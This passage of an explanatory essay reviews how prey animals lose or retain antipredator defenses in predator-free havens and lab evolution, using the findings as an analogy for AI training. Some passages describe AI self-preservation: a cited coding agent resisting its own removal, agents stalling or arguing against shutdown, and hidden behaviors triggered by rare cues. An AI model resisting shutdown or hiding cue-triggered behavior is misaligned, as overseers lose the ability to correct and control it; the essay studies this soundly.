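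Moose mothers learned to be wary by losing a calf, and they had to survive to learn it. In Scandinavia, returning brown bears killed naive adult moose at disproportionately high rates, and those adults had no chance to learn. A population can therefore be able to recover its wariness and still suffer heavy losses before it does.

### The woylies of Perup Sanctuary

Moose and quolls are unusually clear cases. Woylies, rabbit-sized marsupials that hop like kangaroos, are harder to classify. Perup Sanctuary in Western Australia is a haven, a fenced reserve or island that conservationists keep free of some or all predators to protect a threatened species. The 423-hectare sanctuary has held woylies without mammalian predators since 2010. Its first woylies came from the surrounding forest, where foxes and cats still hunt, so the populations inside and outside the fence had the same ancestry until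 very recently.

Researchers measure the woylies' wariness when they trap them for health checks. A handler scores each animal's agitation at five points, starting with the approach to the trap and ending with the examination, and adds up the scores. The handler stands in for a large, unfamiliar predator. Harrison, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits*, found an average score of 5.57 inside the sanctuary and 7.45 outside.

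A frightened woylie mother may also throw her joey out of her pouch, a more drastic defense that distracts the predator while she escapes. The researchers recorded nine of 53 mothers outside the sanctuary doing this when people caught them, and none of 52 inside. Sanctuary animals were also smaller, at about 1,225 grams compared with 1,440 outside, and size helps a woylie escape.

However, woylies on both sides of the fence spent similar shares of their time watching for danger at feeding stations, including those that smelled of fox. Sanctuary woylies ate every peanut the researchers put out, which could mean that they were less afraid or that they were hungrier. At another haven, where a native predator remains, Harrison and colleagues found little difference between woylies inside and outside.

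The decline at Perup was mostly linear over 12 years. If lack of experience were the only cause, the decline would more likely have levelled off once sanctuary-born animals had replaced the founders. A steady decline fits gradual genetic change better, but worsening competition for food could also have changed the animals' growth and behavior a little more each year. Harrison, Wayne and colleagues (2023) report in *Too small and carefree* that woylies became smaller, with shorter feet, within four generations, but say they do not know whether natural selection or a direct response to living conditions was responsible.

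### Seven months among foxes and cats

No one has run a common-garden experiment on Perup's woylies like the one on quolls. *The quick and the dead* (2025) describes the reverse approach, in which researchers moved adults from both sides of the fence to a place with predators. The sanctuary animals' calmness should have lasted if it was fixed and changed if it reflected their surroundings.

In June 2022 the researchers moved 16 woylies from the sanctuary and 20 from outside it to a national park in South Australia, about 2,500 kilometers away, where foxes and cats live at low densities. They tracked 22 of them by radio for up to three months, then trapped intensively across the area after seven months and scored agitation again.

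On this measure, the sanctuary animals had caught up within seven months, which is well short of a woylie's lifetime. According to the study's statistical model, a female from the sanctuary scored about 4.0 before the move and 7.9 afterward. A female from outside it went from about 6.3 to 7.1, a change small enough to be due to chance.

This result is based on only six sanctuary woylies with scores after the move, five of which also had scores from before it. The average would also have risen if predators had killed the calmest animals and no survivor had changed. But scores did rise in the five individuals, and by more than in ten woylies from outside, although the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.077). Learning or some other individual change therefore seems to explain at least part of the recovery, but the animals that survived may have been the ones best able to change.

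It is also not certain that predators caused the change. None of the radio-tracked woylies died from predation during the first three months, and the researchers assumed, without observing it, that every animal had encountered signs of foxes or cats. The woylies from outside the sanctuary made the same journey without becoming much more agitated, which is evidence against the stress of the move being the cause. But animals from a small fenced reserve might find a new landscape more alarming than wild animals do. Releasing some sanctuary woylies at a new site without predators would test this.

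Even after the sanctuary woylies regained their agitation, they appeared less likely to survive than the others. After seven months, the researchers recaptured 47% of them and 63% of the woylies from outside. The difference in survival is probably larger, because sanctuary woylies still entered traps much more readily, which made survivors easier to find. Allowing for this, the estimated chances of survival were about 0.4 for sanctuary woylies and 0.7 for the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). An animal's agitation before the move did not predict how long it survived. Other traits may matter more, and some, such as body size, are much harder for an adult to change.

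### Which defenses can return

An individual animal can reverse the loss when it still inherits a way of becoming wary and lacks only the trigger. Moose have shown this for wolf howls, and woylies probably have for agitation. Blumstein's account predicts the same for wallabies and predator smells. But neither growing up with other quolls nor repeated shocks restored the quolls' aversion to dingo scent. Jolly thinks restoring it would require natural selection, with predators living among the quolls and killing the naive ones.

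In a similar experiment that began in 2014, researchers at Arid Recovery, a reserve in South Australia, put 47 bilbies and 353 burrowing bettongs, both small marsupials, into a large paddock with five feral cats. Three years later, they released some of these bilbies into another paddock with more cats, along with bilbies that had never met a cat. Over 40 days, 67% of the experienced bilbies survived, compared with fewer than 30% of the others, according to Mongabay.

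The improvement could have come from learning, selection or both. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*, which argues for this method, lists both as advantages, since live predators teach the survivors and remove the animals that respond badly. The combination is useful for conservation, but a population's recovery does not show which one caused it. Cats are also recent arrivals in Australia, so the bilbies may have been acquiring a new fear rather than recovering an old one.

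A learner that doesn't show a behavior may still have the capacity for it. A Wyoming moose before the wolves returned and an island quoll would both have seemed fearless in a test with predator cues. But the moose needed only one bad experience to become wary, while the quoll stayed indifferent through repeated shocks. A researcher could not have predicted this difference from a single test.

Similarly, an AI model that shows no self-protection after threat-free training may have lost the ability, or the test may not have given it a reason to use that ability. Zhang and colleagues' coding agent, for example, resisted its own removal far more often when a clinic's notes would have been lost with it. The agent was not trained between the two conditions, so it already had the ability to resist, and the change of situation led it to use that ability more often.

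Testing a model for self-protection in more situations would reveal some hidden capacities, but not one that needs experience to develop, as the moose's did. A developer could look for that kind by briefly training both the model and a comparison model that had never shown self-protection, rewarding self-protection in each, and counting how many updates each needs to learn it. If the first model learned much faster, it had probably kept part of the old behavior, although it might just learn faster in general. Training both on an unrelated task would help distinguish these possibilities.

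## Why a useless defense disappears

Wariness faded much faster in the quolls of Astell Island than in the wall lizards on predator-free islets in the Cyclades. It no longer benefited either population, so the missing benefit alone can't explain the difference.

Lahti and colleagues list other factors that can act on a trait once it is no longer useful. The trait may use up energy, do harm in the new surroundings, or interfere with another trait that matters more. Mutations may damage the genes behind it, chance may spread the damaged versions, and immigrants may arrive from populations that never had the trait. Selection works against a trait that reduces survival or reproduction, but mutation and chance can remove a trait even if it has no such effect.

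### Fitness curves without predators

A fitness curve plots an animal's expected number of surviving offspring against a trait such as flight distance. Where there are predators, the curve peaks at an intermediate distance, because predators catch the lizards that flee too late and the lizards that flee too early lose feeding time. Selection keeps the population near that peak.

Lahti and colleagues describe five shapes the curve can take after a source of selection weakens or disappears. The table applies them to flight distance.

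| Curve without predators | Meaning for flight distance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Every flight distance is equally good | Slow |
| Flat below the old peak, falling above it | Fleeing later costs nothing, but fleeing even earlier wastes energy | Slow |
| Wider peak in the same place | The old distance is still best, perhaps because fleeing has another use, but departures from it matter less | Very slow or none |
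| Peak at a shorter distance | Animals that flee later do better | Fast |
| Low, wide peak at a shorter distance, with flat stretches | Animals that flee later do better, but only down to a certain point | Fast, perhaps leaving a remnant |

Lahti and colleagues use escape behavior as their example of the second shape, and the lizards that still run on predator-free islets fit it. But biologists have rarely measured how much maintaining a trait reduces fitness, and often don't know how long selection on it has been relaxed, so these predicted speeds remain largely untested in the wild.

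### What it costs to run away

Escape theory treats flight as a purchase. An animal that runs pays with energy and interrupted feeding, and what it gets in return is a lower chance of being eaten. It should run when

chance of an attack × loss if attacked > cost of fleeing now

The chance of an attack rises as a predator approaches, so the best flight distance is the point where the expected harm from staying equals the loss from leaving. An animal with a good meal loses more by leaving, so it should let the predator come closer. If there are no predators, the expected harm from staying is zero and every flight is a waste.

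But being ready to flee reduces an animal's feeding only when it actually runs. If a lizard runs from harmless goats and gulls ten times a day and takes three minutes to return to its food each time, it loses half an hour of feeding. A lizard that is just as ready to run loses none on an islet where nothing large moves. Vigilance reduces feeding more, because the animal keeps looking up from its food all day, whether or not anything approaches. If lost feeding were the only factor, vigilance should fade sooner than the readiness to flee.

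Some defenses have disadvantages even when nothing triggers them. Lahti and colleagues call a disadvantage that is present in every environment a constitutive cost. *Culex* mosquitoes, for example, can resist insecticide by making an altered version of an enzyme that their nervous system needs. The altered enzyme works less well, and resistant mosquitoes tend to be smaller, survive winter less often and fall prey more often. They had these disadvantages even while people sprayed insecticide, but the benefit of resistance outweighed them then.

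A contingent cost arises only in some environments. The threespine stickleback, a small fish, has bony plates along its sides that protect it from larger fish. Sticklebacks that moved from the ocean into lakes met fewer of these predators, so the plates were less useful. Growing the plates also slowed their growth in fresh water, though not in salt water. Many lake populations have lost some or all of their plates.

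Old defenses may have milder side effects than new ones because evolution has had longer to reduce them. In one population of potato beetles in New England, one of the harmful side effects of insecticide resistance weakened between 1999 and 2005, apparently through further genetic changes. Animals have been fleeing predators for far longer than beetles have faced insecticide, so much of the harm from merely being able to flee may have disappeared long ago.

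### From a cost to a speed

The breeder's equation converts the strength of selection into a rate of change:

response = heritability × selection differential

The response is the change in a population's average for a trait from one generation to the next. Heritability is the share of the differences among animals that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on. The selection differential is the parents' average for the trait, weighted by each parent's number of offspring, minus the average of their whole generation.

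Suppose a population's flight distance averages 10 meters and food is short. Bolder animals eat more and have more young, so the parents' average is 9.5 meters, which makes the selection differential −0.5 meters. If heritability is 0.3, the response is 0.3 × −0.5 = −0.15 meters, and the next generation will average 9.85 meters. After 13 generations of equally strong selection, the average flight distance will be 1.95 meters shorter, a loss of about a fifth.

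These inputs are illustrative and do not come from any study of quolls or lizards. A differential of half a meter is strong selection if most animals' flight distances are within about a meter of the average. With a differential of −0.05 meters, flight distance would shrink by only 20 centimeters over the same 13 generations, which researchers could easily miss in the field. Selection should also weaken as the population approaches its new optimum, so the calculation is unreliable over hundreds of generations.

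If flight distance doesn't affect reproduction, the expected selection differential is zero, and so is the response, however heritable the trait is. The equation therefore predicts no change in flight distance when predators disappear and nothing else acts on it.

### Crowding in havens

Jolly and Phillips suspect that selection caused the quolls to lose their antipredator behavior, because a trait that didn't matter to fitness would be unlikely to disappear so fast. They explain how competition for food could cause such a loss, and their explanation may apply to predator-free havens in general.

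Predators can keep a population smaller than its food supply could support. When conservationists move animals to a haven, the population often grows until food runs short, and the animals then compete mainly with one another. An animal that stops feeding early to stay safe, or avoids anything unfamiliar, eats less than a bolder neighbor. Relaxed selection then becomes reversed selection, which Jolly and Phillips call "directional selection toward predator naivete."

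On this account, selection against caution depends on how hungry the animals are, so feeding them or removing some of them should slow the loss of caution even without predators. Jolly and Phillips suggest both measures to preserve wariness in havens. Comparing havens with and without extra food would also test their explanation.

Crowding explains a loss of general caution better than it explains the loss of aversion to dingo scent that researchers measured in the quolls. An island without dingoes has no dingo scent, so the aversion would rarely, if ever, have kept a quoll from food. Competition could have removed the aversion only if the aversion shares a genetic basis with general caution, so that selection against caution weakens both.

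### Fearfulness and fertility

Such links between traits are common. In pleiotropy, one gene affects several traits, so selection on one trait can change the others. A well-studied example is the Mexican cave tetra, a fish that lives in dark caves and has lost its eyes. Lahti and colleagues explain that increased signaling by the gene *sonic hedgehog* gives the fish more taste buds but also makes its eye lenses degenerate. If extra taste buds help the fish find food in the dark, selection for them could remove the eyes as a side effect.

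In *The best of both worlds*, LeBas, Rodger and colleagues (2024) propose a similar link between fearfulness and fertility. Much of their evidence comes from farms. In a 20-year experiment, researchers bred one calm and one nervous line of merino sheep, selecting only for how agitated the animals became in tests. The nervous ewes ended up less fertile than the calm ones. They showed less interest in mating, ovulated at lower rates and had fewer multiple pregnancies. But their lambs stood up sooner after birth and made more attempts to escape, which would help them where there are predators.

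Breeders selected other flocks for fertility traits, such as the number of twins and the survival of lambs, and this had a similar effect on fear. When a person threatened these sheep in an arena, they stayed closer and moved less than unselected sheep.

LeBas and colleagues think the connection comes from the hormones and brain chemicals that regulate both stress and reproduction, especially serotonin. The calm and nervous sheep differ in genes that affect serotonin, and mink and foxes bred for tameness also have different brain serotonin levels. If the same link exists in marsupials, calmer animals in a haven would have more young, and this alone would make the population calmer, even if every animal had enough to eat.

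The proposal is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it in a haven. A meta-analysis that LeBas and colleagues cite found that bolder animals reproduce more successfully in captivity but not in the wild. They suspect that bold animals in the wild die sooner, which would hide the effect. But the link might instead depend on captivity. Farm sheep regularly meet people, so a nervous ewe might be frightened often enough to lower her fertility, while a woylie in a quiet reserve would not. LeBas and colleagues also cite field experiments in which fear of predators reduced wild animals' fertility, but researchers frightened those animals on purpose, so the experiments don't show that a fearful temperament lowers fertility where nothing is frightening.

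LeBas and colleagues suggest comparing the genomes of haven populations that have lost their wariness with those of related populations that still face predators. Differences in genes that affect both serotonin and fertility would support their explanation.

### Mutation and chance

A useless defense can decay even if it doesn't reduce an animal's survival or reproduction. Copying DNA introduces errors, and a random error is much more likely to damage a working gene than to improve it. While a defense is useful, selection removes the damaged copies. Once the defense is useless, those copies can spread by genetic drift.

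The expected speed of this process is easy to calculate for a defense that depends on a single gene. Suppose each copy of the gene has a 0.00001 chance per generation of a mutation that disables it, which is again an illustrative number. Then:

new disabled copies per generation = number of gene copies × 0.00001

chance that a given disabled copy eventually replaces all others = 1 ÷ number of gene copies

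Multiplying the two gives 0.00001 per generation. Population size doesn't affect this result, because a larger population produces more disabled copies but each is less likely to spread through the whole population. The probability that the population still has the working gene after *t* generations is about (1 − 0.00001)^*t*, which falls to one half after ln 2 ÷ 0.00001, or about 69,000 generations. That is about 69,000 years for an animal that breeds once a year, like the quoll. The chance of losing the gene in this way within 13 generations is about 1 in 7,700.

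Neutral loss can be faster than this. If a defense needs 100 genes and damage to any one of them disables it, the half-life drops to about 690 generations. Some founders of a population may also already carry damaged copies, and in a small population drift can spread those quickly, though it can also eliminate them.

Field estimates also suggest neutral decay is slow. Lahti and colleagues describe a study of trembling aspen, a tree that can spread for centuries by sending up new stems from its roots. Older clones had less viable pollen, corresponding to a decline in sexual fitness of 0.0001 to 0.001 per year. If the decline is proportional, sexual fitness would take roughly 700 to 7,000 years to halve.

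Drift can also preserve a defense that slightly reduces fitness. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) explains that drift can fix even harmful mutations if their effect on fitness is no more than about 1 divided by the population size. In a population of 50 breeding animals, selection would therefore have little influence on a defense that reduces fitness by less than about 2%. A small haven might keep such a defense longer than a large one.

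Immigration can speed up the loss of a defense. At a polluted site, a species of worm had evolved resistance to cadmium, a toxic metal. After a cleanup, its resistance declined sharply within 9 to 18 generations. The cleanup had also reduced the number of worms, and many non-resistant worms probably moved in from surrounding areas. Lahti and colleagues think immigration may have worked alongside selection. Immigration cannot explain the loss in the quolls, because newcomers from the mainland could not reach their dingo-free island.

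### Bacteria with only one food

To find out whether an unused ability disappears because it burdens the organism or because mutations build up, researchers need to watch the loss as it happens. They can do this in Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment. Since 1988, researchers have kept 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks where the only sugar is glucose. Every day, they transfer 1% of each culture to fresh medium, and the bacteria go through six or seven generations. The bacteria have had little or no use for their ability to live on most other foods.

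Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, tested these abilities over the first 20,000 generations. He and Lenski also published this work in *Nature*. If abilities disappear because mutations that help the bacteria on glucose harm them in other conditions, most losses should happen early, when the bacteria are adapting fastest, and the same losses should recur in many populations. If mutations simply accumulate, losses should come at a steady rate, differ between populations, and be much more common in three populations that had developed faulty DNA repair and were mutating about 100 times as fast as the others.

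Cooper measured growth on different foods with a dye that responds to the cells' respiration. Of the 64 foods he could analyze, growth had declined across the populations on nine by generation 2,000 and on 16 by generation 10,000. The number had not risen further by generation 20,000. The fast-mutating populations had not lost significantly more than the others. Cooper concluded that the side effects of helpful mutations had caused more of the decline than accumulated damage had.

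One loss, that of the ability to use the sugar ribose, brought a measurable advantage. It occurred in all 12 populations within 2,000 generations. When Cooper tested bacteria that had lost only this ability, they grew slightly better on glucose than their ancestors. The mutations that cause this loss are also unusually frequent, so selection could act on them early.

Leiby and Marx (2014) challenged the general conclusion in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*. They repeated the dye test and found that the signal had dropped even on glucose, although the bacteria's competitive fitness on glucose had risen by about 70% in the first 20,000 generations. The dye was evidently a poor guide to growth, so they measured growth rates directly.

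At generation 20,000, the bacteria showed more improvements than declines on other foods, 165 against 99. By generation 50,000 there were 119 improvements and 167 declines, but fast-mutating bacteria accounted for 115 of the declines and only 39 of the improvements. Bacteria with normal mutation rates still had more improvements than declines, 80 against 52. Five of the seven fast-mutating strains had become worse on nearly every other food.

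Many mutations make proteins less stable, and unstable proteins often work better at lower temperatures. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, the fast-mutating strains recovered growth in 35 of the 61 cases where they had lost it completely, while the other strains recovered it in only 6 of 23 such cases. This would be expected if accumulated mutations had weakened the proteins without destroying them.

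The effect took so long to appear because any particular gene rarely mutates, as a rough calculation shows. Cooper puts the original mutation rate at about one per thousand genomes per generation. *E. coli* has roughly 4,000 genes, so any particular gene mutates about once in 4 million generations. At 100 times that rate, it mutates about once in 40,000 generations, which is within the length of the experiment. Not every mutation disables a gene, so genes should actually be lost even more slowly.

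In his 2014 commentary, Cooper accepted that both processes had shaped the bacteria. The loss of ribose use is still a good example of selection removing an ability quickly, but most unused abilities in the normally mutating populations seem to have reduced fitness too little to disappear. Grant reports in *Deconstructing the Correlated Nature of Ancient and Emergent Traits* that the bacteria even improved at growing without oxygen, though they had not needed to do so for 50,000 generations.

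### Spores and digital organisms

*Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, can turn itself into a spore, a dormant cell that survives heat, radiation and starvation. The burden of this defense depends heavily on whether the cell uses it. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, estimate that forming and reviving one spore takes nearly 10 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, or about 10% of the cell's total energy budget. Forming the spore takes 8 to 10 hours, while a growing cell can divide in an hour or less. A cell that starts a spore shortly before food arrives falls many divisions behind its neighbors.

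In *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025) repeatedly let the bacteria use up their nutrients and then renewed them. Spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer to fresh medium and kept falling until the experiment ended after the eleventh. The populations also changed in parallel, in both behavior and genes. The speed and consistency of the loss suggest that selection caused it.

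A cell with a constant supply of food normally leaves its spore genes switched off and pays only to copy their DNA. Karakoç and colleagues calculated whether selection could act on even this small cost. They compared two kinds of mutation: deletions, which remove a stretch of unused DNA and save the cost of copying it, and neutral substitutions, which change single letters of DNA and save nothing. The relative rate at which the two take over a population is

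deletions ÷ substitutions = [*x* ÷ (1 − e^(−*x*))] × (deletion rate ÷ substitution rate)

where *x* is twice the effective population size multiplied by the advantage of the deletion. The effective population size measures how strongly drift acts, with smaller values meaning more drift. If a deletion has no advantage, the term in square brackets equals 1. Substitutions are then ahead, because they arise nearly three times as often. Deletions overtake them once *x* exceeds about 2.6, which requires an advantage of only about 1.3 divided by the effective population size. Bacterial populations are so large that Karakoç and colleagues expect deletions of about 1,000 letters, the length of a typical gene, to meet this condition.

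Other experiments found less evidence of selection. *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation in Experimental Populations of Bacillus subtilis* (Maughan et al., 2007) analyzed five populations that had evolved without needing spores. Mutation alone could explain the loss of sporulation in four of them, and only one showed evidence that selection had helped. Sporulation depends on many genes, so many different mutations can disable it.

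The reason a trait disappears can also vary with the environment. *The population genetics of phenotypic deterioration in experimental populations of Bacillus subtilis* (2006) examined the loss of the ability to grow on a minimal medium. The bacteria lost this ability in both environments tested. Selection explained the loss in one environment, but the cause in the other remained unclear.

Researchers have also studied these processes in digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete to reproduce. In *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, Ostrowski used experimental evolution to compare two causes of lost abilities, accumulated mutations and the side effects of helpful mutations. In *Ecological Specialization and Adaptive Decay in Digital Organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2007) took programs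 that could perform several computations and let them evolve in an environment where only one of those computations earned energy.

The programs often lost the other abilities as they got better at the rewarded one. Neutral and harmful mutations caused most of these losses. Helpful mutations were rarer, but each was disproportionately likely to destroy an unused ability. Unused abilities can therefore decay in software as well as in living things. However, these programs, like bacteria, accumulate random copying errors, while gradient-based training changes parameters in a calculated direction, so the result may not apply to trained AI systems.

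### Why the cost matters for AI training

A useless trait usually disappears quickly only if it reduces fitness. If it has merely stopped being beneficial, it is expected to disappear slowly. Biologists used to assume that useless traits were neutral and decayed gradually, but Lahti and colleagues report that most studies that specifically looked for selection against such traits have found it.

Threat-free training removes the benefit of self-protection. It may also penalize self-protection, depending on what the system does when nothing threatens it. An agent that stalls or argues against shutdowns nobody has planned wastes steps it could have used for its task. If this lowers its reward, training will work against the habit, much as hunger works against a quoll that is too cautious to feed. An agent that resists only an actual shutdown never resists in threat-free training, so it loses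 no reward. It resembles a lizard that is ready to run but lives on an islet where nothing large ever moves. If such an agent loses its self-protection, something else in training must be the cause, such as side effects of learning other tasks or weight decay, a common technique that shrinks parameters slightly at every step.

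## Why some defenses persist without predators

California ground squirrels in the Lake Tahoe basin, in the Sierra Nevada, have lived without rattlesnakes for an estimated 70,000 years, but they still recognize a rattlesnake as dangerous. A figure in Lahti and colleagues' paper shows one harassing a rattlesnake by throwing sand at it. However, these squirrels have lost nearly all of the venom resistance that protects their relatives elsewhere in California.

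The date is uncertain, and some estimates for Lake Tahoe go as high as 300,000 years. Even the lower figure is far longer than the 13 generations in which northern quolls lost their aversion to dingo scent. Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, review many cases like that of the squirrels. They call a behavior vestigial if selection once maintained it and the animal can still perform it but no longer benefits from it.

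### Eighty squirrels and two kinds of snake

In *Individual variation in the antisnake behavior of California ground squirrels (Spermophilus beecheyi)*, Coss and Biardi (1997) tested 80 wild-caught adult squirrels, eight from each of ten sites in California and Oregon. Rattlesnakes and gopher snakes, which both eat young squirrels, were abundant at five sites and rare or absent at the other five. Each squirrel spent five minutes in a sandy-floored room with a caged rattlesnake and, on another day, five minutes with a caged gopher snake.

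Every squirrel stretched its body, fluffed its tail and became jumpy when it noticed the snake. Most waved their tails from side to side (tail flagging), and nearly all threw sand. Squirrels from the two kinds of site flagged and threw sand about equally often.

However, the squirrels from snake-poor sites had changed in other ways. They fluffed their tails more, a sign of stronger arousal, and watched the snakes for longer, yet they spent more time within striking range of the gopher snake. In squirrels from snake-rich sites, watching, keeping a distance, flagging and throwing sand varied together in several distinct patterns, none of which depended on arousal. Coss and Biardi found little of this structure in squirrels from snake-poor sites. They suggest that selection by snakes had favored squirrels that stay calm during a confrontation, because high arousal may lead to bad decisions.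 Without snakes, the squirrels may have lost this restraint but kept their ability to recognize snakes as dangerous.

Recognizing snakes doesn't seem to require experience. Laboratory-born young from a snake-rich area recognized a gopher snake at 40 to 41 days old, the first day they showed signs of seeing patterns.

Venom resistance seems to fade sooner than snake recognition. Ecology Center's *The Best of Enemies* reports that resistance was high in squirrels near Sunol, which have a long history with rattlesnakes, and lower in squirrels from Davis, whose ancestors had spent 9,000 years without them. It was lower still on river-delta islands that squirrels colonized about 60,000 years ago. Coss and Biardi's sample shows that recognition can outlast resistance, but not how often it does, because they chose their snake-poor sites partly on the basis of low resistance.

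Recognition can also disappear. Arctic ground squirrels have lived without snakes for about 3 million years. *Evolutionary Dissipation of an Antisnake System* (Goldthwaite, Coss and Owings, 1990) compared laboratory-born Arctic squirrels with California squirrels that had no experience of snakes but came from a snake-rich area. Each squirrel met a gopher snake and a domesticated rat in separate trials, both above ground and in an artificial burrow. The California squirrels flagged their tails only at the snake, and in the burrow they harassed it more than twice as much as the rat. The Arctic squirrels made many of the same movements but treated the two animals alike. Above ground, they also went closer to the snake than the California squirrels did, and it struck at them more often.

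The Arctic squirrels could still throw sand. Coss and Biardi report that several threw it vigorously at a caged cat, which resembles the lynx that hunts them in the wild. They also push and throw soil when they dig burrows. They kept the movement, which has other uses, but did not connect it with snakes. The comparison is between two species, though, so something besides the absence of snakes could have contributed to the difference.

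### Fear of snakes or general anxiety

A critic of this research proposed the simpler explanation that squirrels may not recognize snakes as predators, and that a snake may only make them anxious, as many strange things would. Squirrels from snake-rich and snake-poor places might then behave alike only because of the laboratory conditions. Coss replied that the behavior is specialized for dealing with snakes, and that squirrels from additional snake-free populations had kept it too.

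Tests with other animals support his reply. When Coss and Biardi showed ten laboratory-born juveniles a caged gopher snake and a caged cat, the juveniles flagged their tails only at the snake. General anxiety would not explain why a squirrel flags at a snake but not at a cat or a rat. The Arctic squirrels treated a snake much like a rat in a similar setting, which is also evidence against a laboratory artifact.

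However, all the California squirrels in these comparisons came from places with many snakes. The 40 squirrels from snake-poor sites were shown only snakes, so Coss and Biardi could not check how they would react to another strange animal. They flagged about as often as the others, and because flagging appears to be specific to snakes, they probably recognized what they saw. Some of their extra arousal could still be general anxiety. Showing them a cat or a rat too would help separate that anxiety from a response to snakes.

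### Defenses that animals rarely use

Squirrels throw sand at snakes only when they encounter them. This is an example of conditional expression, in which a trait appears only when a particular cue is present, so the defense uses little energy where there are no snakes. Venom resistance, however, depends on substances that must already be in the blood when a snake bites. If maintaining them takes energy, a squirrel uses that energy throughout its life. This may be why resistance faded first, although none of these studies measured how much energy it requires.

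Selection can act on the effects of a conditional trait only when animals express it. The strength of selection is usually given as a selection coefficient, the proportional difference a trait makes to fitness. For a conditional trait, the long-run average is

average selection coefficient = share of generations that express the trait × selection coefficient when they do

If a defense reduces fitness by 5% but animals express it in only one generation out of 1,000, the average selection coefficient against it is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. Selection in an effective population of 1,000 has little influence on effects much smaller than 0.001, the drift threshold given in the previous section and in the textbook chapter *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022). The defense's average effect is one-twentieth of that threshold, so chance would largely decide whether the population keeps it.

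The formula for unused spore genes in the previous section gives a more exact answer. Here *x* is 2 × 1,000 × 0.00005 = 0.1, and a mutation that removes the defense is only about 1.05 times as likely to take over the population as a mutation with no effect. If the defense reduced fitness by 5% in every generation, *x* would be 100, and the mutation would be about 100 times as likely to take over. In a population of a million, *x* is 100 even for the rarely expressed defense. Conditional expression therefore protects a defense that reduces fitness from being lost much better in small populations than in large ones.

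The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If a defense raises fitness by 5% in one generation out of 1,000, selection in a population of 1,000 is too weak to remove mutations that damage the defense. Rarely used genes should therefore accumulate more harmful mutations than genes in constant use.

de Oliveira, Morales and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe*, found this pattern in a soil amoeba. The amoebae live and divide as single cells while they have food. When they starve, they gather into a many-celled body that produces spores, so each social stage follows many generations of solitary life. The researchers compared the genomes of 67 strains and identified 1,650 genes with more than 90% of their activity in the social stage. These genes varied more between strains than other genes did, and they had evolved faster. Competition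 between strains could also speed up evolution, but it should mainly affect the DNA changes that alter proteins. Variation was higher in changes that leave proteins the same as well, which fits weak selection better.

Conditional expression alone therefore can't explain why the squirrels still recognize snakes. It keeps selection from removing the ability, but it doesn't stop mutations from damaging it. At the illustrative mutation rate in the previous section, a defense that needs 100 genes has a half-life of about 690 generations. If a squirrel generation lasts about a year, 70,000 years is roughly 100 half-lives, and recognition should have vanished long ago. Yet all 40 squirrels from snake-poor sites still had it. Either recognition depends on very few genes, or something else has been removing damaged copies of them.

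A rarely used defense can also disappear quickly. Rayner and colleagues describe a study of water fleas that researchers hatched from dormant eggs in old lake sediment. Six of ten strains from a period with many fish changed their response to light when they sensed chemicals from fish. About ten years later, after the number of fish had fallen, only one of ten strains did. Ten strains per period is a small sample, but the difference is large. Rayner and colleagues suggest that being able to detect the chemicals may itself reduce fitness, in which case selection could act on the defense even when no fish triggered it.

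An AI agent that resists only when someone actually tries to shut it down also has a conditional behavior, and language models can have hidden behaviors that only a rare cue triggers.

### Machinery with other uses

Mutations are less likely to erode a defense if the animal also needs the same genes or brain circuits for something else. A mutation that damages the shared part harms the animal even without predators, so selection removes it. Lahti and colleagues call this buttressing pleiotropy. They think it is especially likely for behavior, because finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators all depend on many of the same senses, nerves and hormones. But as of their 2009 review, nobody had directly demonstrated it in a natural population.

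Coss and Biardi suggest that squirrels may still recognize snakes after living without them because the visual processes involved also serve other kinds of perception, and because many of the genes that build the brain affect more than one circuit. They also suggest that snakes killed squirrels so consistently in the past that almost all genetic variation in recognition disappeared, leaving little for selection and drift to act on until new mutations arose. This might delay the loss of recognition, but new mutations could still cause it.

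Crickets provide clearer evidence about neural circuits. On several Hawaiian islands, a parasitic fly finds male field crickets by their song and leaves its young on them. Many males now have altered wings that make little or no sound, which protects them from the fly. Rayner and colleagues report that silent males still rub their wings together as if singing, and that after about 50 generations, males in some populations put in as much effort as before. A mutation that stopped these movements would save energy, but it would probably also disrupt something else the cricket needs, because the nerve cells that produce them are closely integrated with those for other behaviors.

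Nerve circuits can even survive when the animal no longer performs the behavior. Males of another cricket species don't produce the long-range song typical of their relatives, but they made the wing movements for that song when researchers gave them chemicals that activate the relevant nerve cells. Some grasshoppers that lack the muscles and wings for flight have kept much of the nerve circuitry that produces flight in related species.

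Wang and DuBose (2025), in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, modeled how much protection sharing provides. In their model, 20 underlying traits contribute to both a conditional behavior and an everyday one. A number *r* between 0 and 1 sets how each trait divides its contribution. If mutations move a trait a distance *d* away from its best value, then

error in the conditional behavior = *r* × *d*

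error in the everyday behavior = (1 − *r*) × *d*

Fitness falls as the errors grow, but while animals don't use the conditional behavior, only errors in the everyday behavior affect fitness. If *r* is 1, the trait serves only the unused behavior, so selection doesn't act against mutations that damage it. If *r* is 0.5, any mutation that harms the unused behavior harms the everyday one equally, so selection acts against that mutation.

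Wang and DuBose simulated populations of 1,000 for 50 generations in which the conditional behavior went unused. It deteriorated fastest when the two behaviors shared no traits, more slowly when they shared some, and slowest when most traits contributed about equally to both. But when *r* could also mutate, the two behaviors tended to become independent, and the unused one then decayed faster. Sharing traits may therefore delay a loss without preventing it indefinitely. Although the model was not about squirrels, this would fit the ground squirrels, which kept recognition for tens of thousands of years in California but lacked it after 3 million years in the Arctic.

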